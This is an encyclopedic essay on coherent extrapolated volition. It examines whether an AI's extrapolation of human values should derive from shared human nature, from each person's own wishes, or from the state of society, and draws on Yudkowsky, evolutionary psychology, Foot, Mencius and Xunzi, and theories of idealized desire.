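# Whether coherent extrapolated volition is derived from human nature, individual wishes or the state of society

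## What CEV is and what the dispute is about

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do on humanity's behalf. Eliezer Yudkowsky put it forward in 2004 while at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Whoever built such an AI would have to give it a goal, and a bad choice could harm everyone permanently. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what people would agree in wanting if they were better informed, thought better and had developed further together, and then to act on that. It would do this instead of obeying people's present instructions or following moral principles written down by its programmers.

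Readers disagree about where such a calculation starts. On the species view, CEV derives from needs, dispositions and norms typical of human beings, so any society of normal humans would yield the same result. On the individual view, it derives from each person's whole mind, including their wishes about how the extrapolation should go. On the society view, the result depends on the culture and institutions that formed the people. The dispute arose in short forum exchanges, where participants can easily misunderstand one another because "CEV does not depend on society" can mean several different things.

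### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces its key term, volition, with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's volition is for box B even though his decision is for box A.

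Yudkowsky makes this point in several ways. Fred would have been happier with box B, and he would look back and wish he had chosen it. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, whichever it was, and would have picked B had he known the diamond was there. These tests all favor box B, but happiness, hindsight and informed choice may not agree in harder cases.

In a harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer, and the question for his volition is what the code of a well-behaved AI should look like. He would need years of education to answer it, and would have to face moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky concedes that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, and he wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of those future selves. Even so, some of Fred's present wishes bear on the question. He may never have heard of a paperclip, but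 he would not want an AI that covered the solar system with them.

Extrapolating Fred's volition requires knowledge about Fred, which might be a complete readout of his brain state, and a rule for turning that knowledge into a volition. Yudkowsky calls the rule a "dynamic", but a plainer term is "extrapolation procedure". The facts about people from which the extrapolation starts are the "extrapolation base". A rule can be called volition-extrapolating without extrapolating anyone's volition. Yudkowsky gives the example of a rule that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

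### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky calls his 2004 definition poetic and explains it clause by clause. The early clauses change the person. "Knew more" covers the diamond case, where we correct Fred's false belief and see what he asks for. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.

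The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" lets the extrapolation change people's values as well as their beliefs. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says he is protecting other people, but he is really acting out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated less, he would reject the plan and look back on it with horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. This correction is based on Fred's second-order wish, a wish about his own wishes, so the programmers don't have to supply a rule against murder.

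"Had grown up farther together" means that the procedure has to model people as they argue with and influence one another, because Yudkowsky does not want the self that someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. He notes that people predictably do interact, and that social forces are part of what makes them nicer. He lets the procedure leave out some social forces, such as trash television.

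Two clauses in the definition of CEV deal with disagreement. The extrapolation should count where it "converges rather than diverges", so if humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. It should also count where wishes "cohere rather than interfere", a condition about conflict between people rather than between possible futures.

The remaining clauses apply the definition to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that Fred's volition should include only the desires and parts of his personality that he would want included. The AI determines which ones those are before it works out what his volition favours. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" refers to the procedure's ability to rewrite or replace itself.

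Yudkowsky's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, written for the online encyclopedia Arbital, extrapolates a person in three directions: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and greater reflectivity, meaning self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. Both this list and the page's opening summary of CEV for humanity as a whole omit growing up together. The AI acts to the extent that most existing humans, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. For example, if nearly all of them would want not to become paperclips but would never agree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

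### Spread, muddle, distance and coherence

No real extrapolation would be as clear-cut as the example of Fred's boxes. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed some rough measures of what can go wrong, which he called ad hoc.

Spread is how unpredictable your volition is. If there is a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can know or compute, your volition is spread across both outcomes. Muddle is how much your volition contradicts itself, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect, as with Fred's repudiation of the murder. At long distance, the volition would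 be incomprehensible to you.

Coherence is agreement between many people's volitions. It rises as more people agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or more settled philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. A strong, unmuddled preference of 10 percent of humanity might therefore counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted coherence to be easier to block than to create. He wanted the AI to require more coherence to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to rule a narrow range out.

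Yudkowsky expects some coherence partly because he thinks hatreds cancel out while affections add up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other have opposing wishes, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce one another. This illustrates the idea but doesn't establish it, since a majority's shared hatred of one small group would also add up. The design doesn't depend on this argument, however, because the AI must not force volitions to cohere if they don't. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out to have no coherent extrapolated volition.

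### The initial dynamic

All of this describes the first procedure that the AI runs, which Yudkowsky calls the initial dynamic. It is meant to find out what procedure people would prefer, and then perhaps to be replaced by it. The successor might be a better method of extrapolation, a legislature, or no AI of any kind. Within days of writing the rules about how much coherence each sort of action requires, Yudkowsky decided that they were better suited to a pleasant place to live than to the initial dynamic, because a first procedure that required compromise would make compromise almost impossible to remove. He similarly rejected starting with a separate wish for every individual, arguing that a collective procedure can replace itself with an individual one but not the reverse.

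Designers still have to choose a starting procedure. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute treats CEV as a case of social choice, the derivation of group decisions from individual views, and argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out". A process can reconsider its own rules, but its initial rules determine how it does so. Women in the United States and elsewhere, for example, first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Yudkowsky grants much of this. He allows that different satisfactory starting procedures might settle into different stable end points, or might all arrive at the same one. The freedom to revise later therefore doesn't justify leaving the extrapolation base vague.

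### Base, procedure and combining rule

Baum divides the designer's choices into standing (whose values count), measurement (how to obtain them) and aggregation (how to combine them). This report uses a slightly different division, because people who agree about whose values count can still disagree about which facts about those people matter. It separates the extrapolation base, the extrapolation procedure and the rule that combines the results. Arbital uses "extrapolation base" for the set of people whose volitions count, which is Baum's standing, but here it means the facts about those people.

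Some notation helps, and it is this reference's own. Person $i$ has a human nature $n$, common to all normal human beings; a culture $c$, common to the members of a society; and individual traits $g_i$, which cover everything else, from temperament and personal history to second-order wishes. The procedure $E$ turns these into a volition, and the rule $A$ combines the volitions of all $N$ people:

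$$v_i = E(n, c, g_i), \qquad \mathrm{CEV} = A(v_1, \dots, v_N)$$

In a world with several cultures, $c$ needs an index too.

Each view is a claim about which substitutions would change CEV. On the species view, CEV stays the same if $c$ is replaced with any other human culture and each $g_i$ with any other set of traits within the normal human range. On the individual view, changing the $g_i$ can change CEV. On the society view, changing $c$ can change CEV even if $n$ and the mix of individual traits stay fixed. The species view rules out the other two, but those two are compatible with each other. Anyone who feeds a person's whole mind into the procedure also feeds in whatever that person's culture has left there.

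The notation separates human nature, individual wishes and the state of society, but they are mixed together in real people. Everyone grows up in a culture, and a scan of Fred's brain would not show the three as distinct parts. $E$ is not really fixed in advance either, because the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets a person's second-order wishes help steer it. Two people who differ only in how much they want tradition to count might undergo quite different extrapolations, so a small difference in the base could grow.

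Yudkowsky says that the AI is trying to extrapolate the volition of a population, not of any one individual. He suspects that most fine details of individual minds may only add to the spread, or fail to cohere with everyone else's. Differences in $g_i$ could then drop out at the combining rule $A$ even if $E$ had preserved them all. But a culture that everybody shares would affect every $v_i$ in the same way, and $A$ would treat the result as strong agreement. So even if personal quirks drop out in a large population, it doesn't follow that culture does.

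### Two ways for society to make no difference

A defender of the species view who says that society makes no difference may mean independence by input, where cultural facts never enter the procedure, so $E$ takes $n$ but not $c$. Or the defender may mean independence by convergence, where cultural facts do enter but the procedure removes their effect, so that $E(n, c, g_i) = E(n, c', g_i)$ for any two human cultures $c$ and $c'$.

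Independence by input carries very different commitments. It would hold only if CEV were designed to leave culture out of its input. Its defender has to say what remains of a person without culture, and why the wishes of that remainder should count as the wishes of anyone alive. Yudkowsky does mention something similar, extrapolation from an idealised generic human, but only as a fallback in case the ordinary version of CEV fails.

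Independence by convergence requires no subtraction. It is a prediction about how minds change when they learn and think, and it could hold for some cultures but not others. In Yudkowsky's story about Steve, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy, as the Islets worldview promises. With more knowledge, Fred would stop believing in celestial beings, but in Yudkowsky's telling he would still wish to be free of hatred. Here the procedure has removed a cultural belief about the facts. If the Islets had also taught Fred to put a guest's safety above his brother's, no discovery about the universe would obviously refute that value. It might fade as Fred reflected, or it might be stable under reflection, meaning that he would keep it after full information and thought. If two cultures instil opposed values that are both stable in this sense, independence by convergence is false, but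 independence by input is unaffected.

Convergence also takes time, which Yudkowsky calls distance. He says he could accept a rule under which the AI extrapolates far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to cohere and gives their more distant selves a veto. If the effects of culture disappeared only at long distance, they would still be present in the medium-distance wishes the AI acted on. Someone who relies on convergence therefore has to make the stronger claim that it happens early enough, not just eventually.

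Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate society's values to bias the AI systems that draw on them, and lists CEV among the affected proposals. Independence by input would entirely prevent manipulation through culture, whereas independence by convergence would protect CEV only if the procedure removed the effects of propaganda as reliably as those of ordinary upbringing.

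### Society as a condition for finding the answer

Someone can deny that society changes the correct answer and still care a great deal about the kind of society in which people look for it. Similarly, physicists need good laboratories to measure the electron's mass accurately, even though the laboratories don't affect what that mass is.

The philosopher William MacAskill defines a viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future" in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. He thinks a society can improve its position without knowing its destination, just as a teenager with no idea what to do in life can still see that a good education keeps options open. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, people with the motive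 and ability to reflect on their values, and collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time.

The annotated version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, requires a viatopia's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. MacAskill (2025) had used "viatopia" slightly earlier, in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, for a society able to guide itself towards near-optimal outcomes.

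MacAskill's essay does not discuss CEV, and a viatopia need not end in one, but it would be a sensible place from which to attempt one. People would have time to check the procedure, no war would push them into running an early draft, and no faction could easily restrict $A$ to its own members. These conditions affect the chance that people build the $E$ and $A$ they meant to build, or get to run them at all, but they are not part of $c$. A defender of the species view can therefore consistently say that a dystopia with the right facts about human nature and the right procedure would reach the right answer, and that a dystopia is very unlikely to have either. Someone who holds the society view might instead think a dystopia could run the procedure without a mistake, and fear this because the procedure would faithfully extrapolate the people whom the dystopia had formed.

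Input and condition are harder to tell apart when a society does the reflecting itself instead of leaving it to an AI's model. In a viatopia, living people would deliberate for years under actual institutions. Those institutions would then be part of $E$, because they would fill much of the role that "had grown up farther together" has in CEV. Someone who values viatopia purely as a condition would have to explain why good deliberation should reach the same conclusions whichever culture began it, which is again the claim of independence by convergence.

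## The view that CEV is derived from human nature

On the species view, the AI's first job is closer to working out an ethical theory than to collecting wishes. It would study human nature and derive from it how a wiser and better informed humanity would want important decisions to go, regardless of what people currently want. The view's defenders, who have set it out mainly in forum comments, present it as the original intent of CEV, though they admit to supplying details that Yudkowsky never gave.

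The species view takes CEV to be an instruction about the human species rather than about individual minds. Suppose an AI examines the minds of a married couple and of two presidents who are at odds. If it is instructed to build each mind a utopia based on that mind's current values, it will probably design four utopias. If it is instructed to identify the standard cognitive architecture of their species and build a utopia for minds of that kind, it will design one, because the four minds are the same at that level of abstraction.

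### From brains to a common good

The method begins with a search for the decision procedure that humans have in common. Defenders picture something like a template that different people fill in differently, rather than a list of things everybody wants. For example, a mother may be devoted to her children and a monk to his order, but both might weigh a promise against a temptation in much the same way. Whether such a template exists is an empirical question, and the method fails without one.

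Next, someone has to extract the template. Defenders describe this step as applied neuroscience, because people don't know most of what their brains do when they make decisions, so asking them how they decide wouldn't be enough. Human scientists could in principle do this work before anyone built a superintelligence. That would ease a common worry about CEV, that an AI would have to read everyone's brain before it had the values that would make this safe. A study of comparatively few brains might be enough to describe something common to the species, just as anatomists can describe the human heart without examining everyone's.

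The extracted procedure would still have human faults, which the method corrects using standards in the procedure itself. People judge some choices to be hasty, unfair or based on a falsehood, and this ability is part of how they decide. Applying those standards to the whole procedure would improve it, and the improved procedure might contain better standards that could be applied in the same way. Defenders call this "renormalization", a word that Yudkowsky sometimes borrowed from physics, where it covers techniques for finding which features of a system still matter when one ignores the fine detail.

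Write $d_0$ for the extracted procedure and $R(d)$ for the result of correcting a procedure $d$ by its own standards. The method repeats the correction until it changes nothing:

$$d_{k+1} = R(d_k), \qquad d^* = R(d^*)$$

If $d_0$ depends only on human nature, so does $d^*$. Culture is then not an input to $d^*$, so there is no need to predict that different cultures would converge.

The equations assume that the corrections end and that $R$ has a single result. Human standards may not guarantee either. For example, the template might include a tendency to favour one's own children and a demand to treat like cases alike. Someone who corrects the favouritism to meet that demand could conclude that all children matter equally or that every parent may favour their own, since both rules are consistent. If the template contains nothing else that settles the choice, whoever runs the method has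 to make it by drawing on something other than universal human nature.

So far the method has improved a template for one mind, but CEV is supposed to guide an AI that acts for everyone. The last step applies the same correction to the ordinary human concept of a common good. The rule for combining people's interests would then also come from human nature, so the programmers would not have to choose a voting system.

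On the species view, an individual's needs and tastes affect how the AI applies its principles, but not the principles themselves. Defenders expect these principles to be very abstract. Humans love food, sex and travel, but they can also think about how to treat a creature that has no use for any of these, so an AI should not treat the value of these things as an axiom. It would feed a hungry person because its more general principles imply that a creature with that need should be fed. Similarly, Fred's taste for diamonds could affect what the AI does for Fred without changing those principles.

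### Saints, sinners and dystopias

Defenders say that if the method works, CEV should come out the same whether scientists study the brain of a saint or a sinner, provided that the person is a normal member of *Homo sapiens*. The sinner has filled in the template badly, but extraction recovers only the template. Defenders say the same about people formed by a dystopia. Children whom a regime has trained to inform on their parents would still have the ordinary human capacities for attachment and for shame at betrayal, and the regime would only have changed how the children use those capacities.

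The moral opinions that people express are a poor guide to whether they share a template. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* treats a person's morality as a compact specification rather than a flat list of verdicts, so people can be wrong about what their own morality implies. His character Bob may have a false belief about whether fetuses are aware of the outside world. He may also have decided what counts as a person while confused about consciousness, and might have drawn the line elsewhere had he understood it better. Two people with the same specification could therefore disagree strongly, and propaganda could give them opposite opinions without changing that specification. But the argument about error does not show that different people have the same specification.

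Some people expect much the same result for a different reason. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), guesses that running CEV on him alone would differ little or not at all from running it on all humanity. He reports that alignment researchers regularly make the similar point that it should make no difference to the result who builds the AI, if they do the work properly. He calls such a result a "path-independent attractor-well", a good outcome that the process reaches from many starting points. In his own case, he explains, his extrapolated self might decide to run humanity's CEV because he cares about fairness and about humanity's ability to choose its future. That explanation depends on Soares's own values, so it gives no reason to expect the same from a sinner whose extrapolated self would rather keep control.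 The species view is true only if the sinner's extrapolated self agrees too.

### The psychological unity of humankind

The main argument for a shared human decision procedure comes from evolutionary biology. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides set it out in a 1990 paper on the universality of human nature and the uniqueness of the individual, and Yudkowsky made it in a 2008 essay, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*.

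A complex adaptation, such as an eye or the machinery behind an emotion, needs many genes working together. Suppose one needs six genes, and 10 percent of the population carries each of them, independently of the others. Only $0.1^6$ of people, or one in a million, would have all six. A person who had them would pass on only some to each child, and the other parent would almost certainly lack the rest, so sexual reproduction would break up the combination in the next generation. If 99 percent of people carried each gene, about 94 percent would have all six.

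Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve one part at a time. A gene that is useful alone spreads until nearly everyone has it. A second gene that helps only when the first is present gives its carriers a regular advantage only after that, and then it spreads too. By the time the mechanism is complex, nearly every member of the species has its parts. Men and women differ in complex ways, but each sex carries almost all the genes for both designs, and a genetic switch early in development selects between them.

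This argument gives good reason to expect that humans everywhere have the same basic machinery for fear, anger, attachment and planning. It would be very surprising if one population had a complicated emotion that another had no machinery for. Exceptions are possible because a chromosome can pass on a block of genes together. In the ruff, a wading bird, an inverted stretch of chromosome produces males with different plumage and mating behaviour. Deep hereditary divisions within a species are therefore unlikely, though not impossible.

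This argument is much weaker on how strongly people's shared mechanisms operate in each person. Two people can both have the machinery for anger while one loses his temper ten times as often, and this difference requires no new machinery. Tooby and Cosmides accepted that personality differences are partly heritable. They explained much of this as minor variation around a common design, some of it a side effect of selection for biochemical diversity, which makes it harder for parasites to adapt to their hosts. Minor variation in design can still matter ethically. If everyone feels both loyalty and fairness but people weigh them differently, they may make opposite choices when these conflict, and a procedure that corrects itself by its own standards might make the difference larger.

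Learning leaves a bigger gap in this view. All normal children can acquire a language, and that capacity lets some grow up speaking Finnish and others Japanese. Humans may likewise have a universal mechanism for absorbing the norms of the people around them, which would make shared human nature part of the reason moralities differ. Scientists who extracted this mechanism would not get any particular norms with it. Unless they added some, CEV would leave out everything people normally learn from their culture. But to add them, they would have to choose a culture or a way of combining several, and the result would then depend on society.

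How united humans seem also depends on what they are compared with. Yudkowsky has stressed how large the space of possible minds is, and almost any coherent set of goals belongs to some mind in it. Compared with that whole range, humans are very similar, and none of them is likely to want a universe of paperclips on reflection. But two people can be this similar and still find each other's ideal worlds intolerable. The species view needs them to want the same thing on reflection, or things so similar that the AI would act the same way on either.

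### Norms that come from the species

Even a perfect account of the shared procedure would only describe what causes humans to decide as they do. We couldn't tell from it which parts are standards and which are faults. Universality wouldn't settle this, since envy may be just as universal as fairness. Defenders of the species view acknowledge the problem, which is why they call the work applied neuroscience. But applying neuroscience requires norms, and defenders have to find those in human nature too.

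*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes using evolutionary psychology to define human values, as an alternative to CEV. In discussing the proposal, its author also treats the willingness to reflect on our values and change them as an adaptation, used mainly when we notice that our evolved values have become maladaptive. This makes reflection part of human nature, which suits the species view. But if "maladaptive" means bad for reproduction, the standard is an aim that few people regard as their highest. If it means bad in some other way, the standard has to come from somewhere other than natural selection.

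Philippa Foot offered a different source of norms in *Natural Goodness* (2001), building on Michael Thompson's work on how we describe living things. Thompson starts from sentences such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". It describes how life goes for that kind of creature, and is not a statistical claim, since most mayflies die before they can breed. An individual that departs from the pattern is to that extent defective. For Foot, a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective, and so is an oak with shallow roots. Human beings depend on promises and trust to cooperate, so she holds that a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him is defective in the same sense.

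A theory like this would let proponents of the species view distinguish standards from faults. Cruelty could be as common among humans as early death is among mayflies and still not belong to the human form of life, and the sinner's example would not count against the saint's. But Foot does not derive the human form of life from genes, and she distinguishes her idea of function from the evolutionary biologist's, so neuroscience alone would not find what she describes.

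A deeper difficulty is that her standard applies to people whether or not they would ever accept it, whereas CEV is meant to be something people would want. John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf can grant that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why it should join in. Extrapolation gives people more of this ability to question the norms of their species, and it might lead some of them to reject one. If the AI then followed the norm rather than the people, it would not be following their volition.

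Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, fits CEV better, because he looks for goodness in what people themselves feel and approve. Schwitzgebel (2006), in *Human Nature and Moral Education in Mencius, Xunzi, Hobbes, and Rousseau*, interprets Mencius's claim that human nature is good as a claim about development. Mencius held that all normal hearts delight in what is right, much as all normal palates prefer roughly the same tastes. In his examples, anyone who suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well first feels compassion, and a beggar who is insulted while being given food has an impulse to refuse it, even if he may starve. Mencius calls such reactions sprouts, and thinks that people become good by attending to them and extending them to less obvious cases.

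Mencius has his own saint-and-sinner case in King Xuan, a vicious ruler who once felt an urge to save an ox from slaughter while he let his innocent subjects perish. Mencius invites him to reflect on why he felt for the ox but does not act for the people. This is close to extrapolation on a small scale, since Mencius corrects a bad man by a standard the man already has.

Mencius describes Ox Mountain, which was once covered in trees. People from a nearby state cut them down and cattle grazed on the new shoots, until visitors supposed that nothing had ever grown there. Mencius thinks the visitors were wrong about the mountain's nature. A defender of the species view could similarly argue that if decades of tyranny have made the people of a dystopia callous, their callousness does not show what human nature is.

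Xunzi, writing in the third century BCE, thought human nature was bad. People are born with a fondness for profit and feelings of hate, and following these leads them to violence. In his account, sage kings invented morality as a set of constraints, and people need long effort to bring their desires into line with it. Mencius compares moral growth to a sprout, while Xunzi compares it to straightening a warped board. On Schwitzgebel's reading, they disagree about whether morality emerges in normal development when people reflect for themselves, or whether others have to impose it from outside. He thinks evidence could help to settle this. The answer matters a great deal for the species view because, if Xunzi is right, the standards that the method is meant to find in human nature came from culture, and a procedure that left culture out would extract people's appetites without the rules they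 use to correct them.

Mencius gives only limited support to leaving society out, since the sprouts in his analogy need soil and rain. Schwitzgebel points out that biologists don't take an ant from its colony or a wolf from its pack to study its natural behavior, and that a fairly stable society is part of the normal environment of any social animal. A child who grows up starved of human contact may have no language and fear other people, and nobody would study that child to learn what humans are like underneath their culture. So scientists can't find human nature by subtracting society. They could instead look for traits that develop across a broad range of normal societies, so that the answer didn't depend on any one culture. But they would have to decide which societies are normal, and whether a dystopia is one of them.

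### Whether there is a normal human

The saint-and-sinner claim also depends on a standard of normality, since it covers only normal members of the species. David Hull, a philosopher of biology, argued in *On Human Nature* (1986) that biology supplies no such standard. A species is a lineage that changes over time, and evolution depends on the variation among its members, so variation isn't a departure from some correct type. Few if any traits belong to all humans and to no other species, and any that did would be a temporary result of evolution, not the essence of being human. Biology also doesn't establish one course of development as the proper one, since the same genes produce different people in different environments.

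Edouard Machery replied in *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008). He gave up the idea of a human essence and defined human nature more modestly, as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. These properties needn't be universal or unique to humans, so walking on two legs counts even though some people can't walk. The definition excludes beliefs that nearly everyone picks up from experience, such as that water is wet. Hull's objections don't refute this notion of human nature, and the argument for psychological unity requires nothing stronger.

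Machery, however, defends human nature only as a description, not as a norm. Someone who lacks one of its properties is unusual, but it doesn't follow that anything is wrong with them or that their wishes should count for less. Proponents of the species view can use his concept to specify what they want to extract, but they still need to explain why the typical part of a person should have authority over that person's future when the rest of the person does not.

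Schwitzgebel keeps the normative sense and makes it explicit. He calls a trait natural to an individual if it arises through normal development in a normal, nutritive environment, and not through injury, disease, malnutrition or imposition from outside. A trait is natural to the species if it is natural to normal members in a broad range of normal environments. He grants that people can hide political judgments in each use of "normal", and gives homosexuality as an example. Those who deny that it is natural tend to say that others imposed it, or that the person or the upbringing was abnormal. American psychiatry classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a team that screened its subjects for normality in 1960 could have excluded gay people and believed that the exclusion was scientific.

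Mencius may have made a similar mistake in his list of universal reactions. He says that people who see animals eating their dead parents' bodies will want to bury the bodies, but some Tibetans give their dead to vultures as an act of piety. Defenders of the species view warn against this kind of error, in which an assumption the researchers don't notice helps determine the result. Comparing many cultures would expose some of these assumptions, but not those that all the researchers share.

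### What defenders of the view concede

Forum defenders of the species view concede that nobody has rigorously specified the relevant facts about human nature or the extrapolation procedure. *SIAI CV critique*, a response to the Singularity Institute's proposal, objects that it is unclear how the AI would recognise human volition. More data about the brain would not be enough to answer this, because even a complete physical description would not label any brain state as a preference. If a smoker craves a cigarette and wishes he didn't, the description would include both the craving and the wish, but someone would still have to decide which of them expresses what he wants, and on what grounds.

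June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is one of the more detailed sketches of a CEV-like method for deriving a consistent set of goals from the conflicting imperatives in an actual brain. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. This may be a reasonable way to define the target, but it doesn't show that the target would be the same for every brain, and adult brains have already been shaped by years in some culture.

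Defenders also concede that some methods of extrapolating values would give results that depend heavily on the state of society, on which individuals the researchers used as models, or even on those individuals' whims. They can reply that these are the wrong methods. But they accept that culture and genetic variation can probably affect the outcome of even the right method, because both can alter human nature itself. The shared decision procedure may depend on upbringing as well as genes. If so, scientists who extracted it from the citizens of a dystopia would get a procedure partly shaped by that dystopia.

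The claim that society makes no difference to CEV describes an ideal that an actual extrapolation might meet only in part. It would hold for the parts of human decision-making that no upbringing can change, and nobody knows how large those parts are. The evolutionary argument suggests that they include a good deal of cognitive machinery, but it is much less clear that they include enough values to determine what an AI should do.

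Even if the species view is right about what humans share, a critic can still object to basing CEV on it. A utopia designed for the standard human mind might suit most people reasonably well, but someone living in it could fairly say that the AI had extrapolated a typical human being instead of her. Defenders can answer that the AI would take account of her needs when it applied the utopia's principles, but she might also want a say in the principles themselves.

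## The view that CEV is derived from each person's own wishes

On the individual view, everyone has a say in the principles that guide the AI. The AI starts from each person's whole mind as it is now, including any wishes about how that mind may change, and then looks for agreement. Human nature matters because it is part of every mind, but the rest of each mind matters too.

One commenter on Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), an essay about what powerful people would want on reflection, wrote that CEV combines the extrapolated volitions of individuals and is "meant to depend fully on the state of every particular person" and on how that person wishes the extrapolation to go. If so, two populations of normal humans could have different CEVs. According to the same discussion, what the AI works out for one person is strictly that person's extrapolated volition,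 and "coherent" mainly refers to combining the volitions of many people. If one person's wishes conflict, the AI should show the conflict to an idealized version of that person and ask how to resolve it, because the choice is that person's alone.

The earlier example of a married couple and two presidents comes from a 2022 forum exchange. A critic of the species view, who was one of the spouses, confidently predicted that all four people would have quite different CEVs. The critic doubted that anyone could specify their shared cognitive architecture well enough to build a utopia for it, and said that in any case such an algorithm "does not derive my CEV in any useful sense".

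The critic has a point about the word "my". Suppose an AI could swap all of a woman's wishes for a stranger's and still get the same answer. That answer may describe something important, but not what she in particular wants. A defender of the species view can reply that CEV was supposed to belong to humanity, not to her. But humanity has no brain of its own for the AI to extrapolate. If the AI ignores everything that distinguishes one person's wishes from another's, the defender still has to explain in what sense humanity wants the result.

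In the discussion of Habryka's essay, one commenter who would rather extract a shared human decision procedure partly accepts the individual view, agreeing that genes, culture and life events all help determine how an individual decides. Part of the extrapolation would then depend on how people have filled in the human template, and part only on the template's structure. The remaining disagreement is over how large each part is, which nobody can settle without a worked-out procedure.

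On the individual view, people's own wishes govern how the AI corrects their present wishes, rather than the AI granting those wishes as they are. Novikov (2022), in *Humanity as an entity*, takes this idea nearly as far as possible. He thinks designers needn't build extrapolation into the AI's goal, because people already want it. Few of us would like an AI to act on wishes that rest on delusions, or that would horrify us if we understood ourselves better. Novikov expects that a religious fundamentalist who became more intelligent and self-aware, and learned the truth about the world, would correct his errors himself. The extrapolation would also stop where people wanted it to. At some point an extrapolated person might ask the AI not to make him any smarter, because that would destroy contradictions that make him who he is. Novikov offers this as an alternative to CEV, though CEV's clause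 "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" already includes much of this idea.

### Two people who want the same thing

Suppose Ines and Marta each have a brother with a failing shop, and each wants to give her brother $5,000 to keep it open. They grew up in the same town, have similar temperaments and care about strangers about as much as each other. They differ in one second-order wish. Ines wants any sound argument to be able to change her priorities. Marta wants this for all her priorities except loyalty to her family, because she has watched people talk themselves out of their obligations and doesn't want to do the same.

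The AI first extrapolates what Ines and Marta would want if they had better information. They would learn that both shops will close within a year whatever anyone does, and that both brothers would do better with money for retraining. Both women would then change their minds and want to pay for the retraining. Marta's exemption makes no difference here, because it protects her loyalty to her brother, not her beliefs about what would help him.

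Next the AI extrapolates Ines and Marta as they consider moral arguments. One argument has the premise that people's needs matter equally, whoever they are related to. Suppose the same 5,000 dollars would save a stranger's life. Ines finds the premise plausible and can't fault the reasoning, so she now wants the money to go to the stranger and sees her earlier preference as a bias. Marta follows the reasoning just as well, but she rejects the premise because accepting it would mean abandoning her brother. She hasn't made a logical mistake. Logic rules out accepting the premises of a valid argument while denying its conclusion, but it doesn't determine whether to give up a premise or accept the conclusion.

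The gap can then widen. Ines, having given up one form of partiality, meets similar arguments about friends and compatriots. Marta treats family loyalty as settled and reasons from it, so she becomes more confident that special obligations are real and finds more of them. After long reflection they might want quite different inheritance laws, although they began with the same wish and differed only in how they wanted argument to affect it. In the earlier notation, $n$ and $c$ are the same for both women and $g_i$ differs in a single item.

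A powerful AI could make part of this disagreement harmless by saving the stranger and retraining both brothers. It couldn't remove the disagreement about principles, which would return whenever something stayed scarce or people had to agree on a common rule. A defender of the species view would ask which attitude toward argument the human template supports and treat the other woman's attitude as a fault. On the individual view, each woman's attitude governs her own extrapolation, and the AI acts only on what their results share.

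### Theories of idealized desire

Philosophers studied improved versions of people's desires long before anyone proposed giving them to AI. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which treats extrapolation as an account of what "right" means, lists several close antecedents. They include the ideal advisor theory of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, and Nelson Goodman and John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit. Bernard Williams and David Lewis did related work. They and Railton addressed different questions, but all three start from the motives of actual people.

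In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), Williams argues that a person has a reason to act only if sound deliberation could lead to the action from motives the person already has. He defines motives broadly, including patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and long-term projects. Deliberation can correct these motives. If a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin, Williams says that he has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Telling him what is in the bottle would be the same kind of correction as telling Fred which box holds the diamond.

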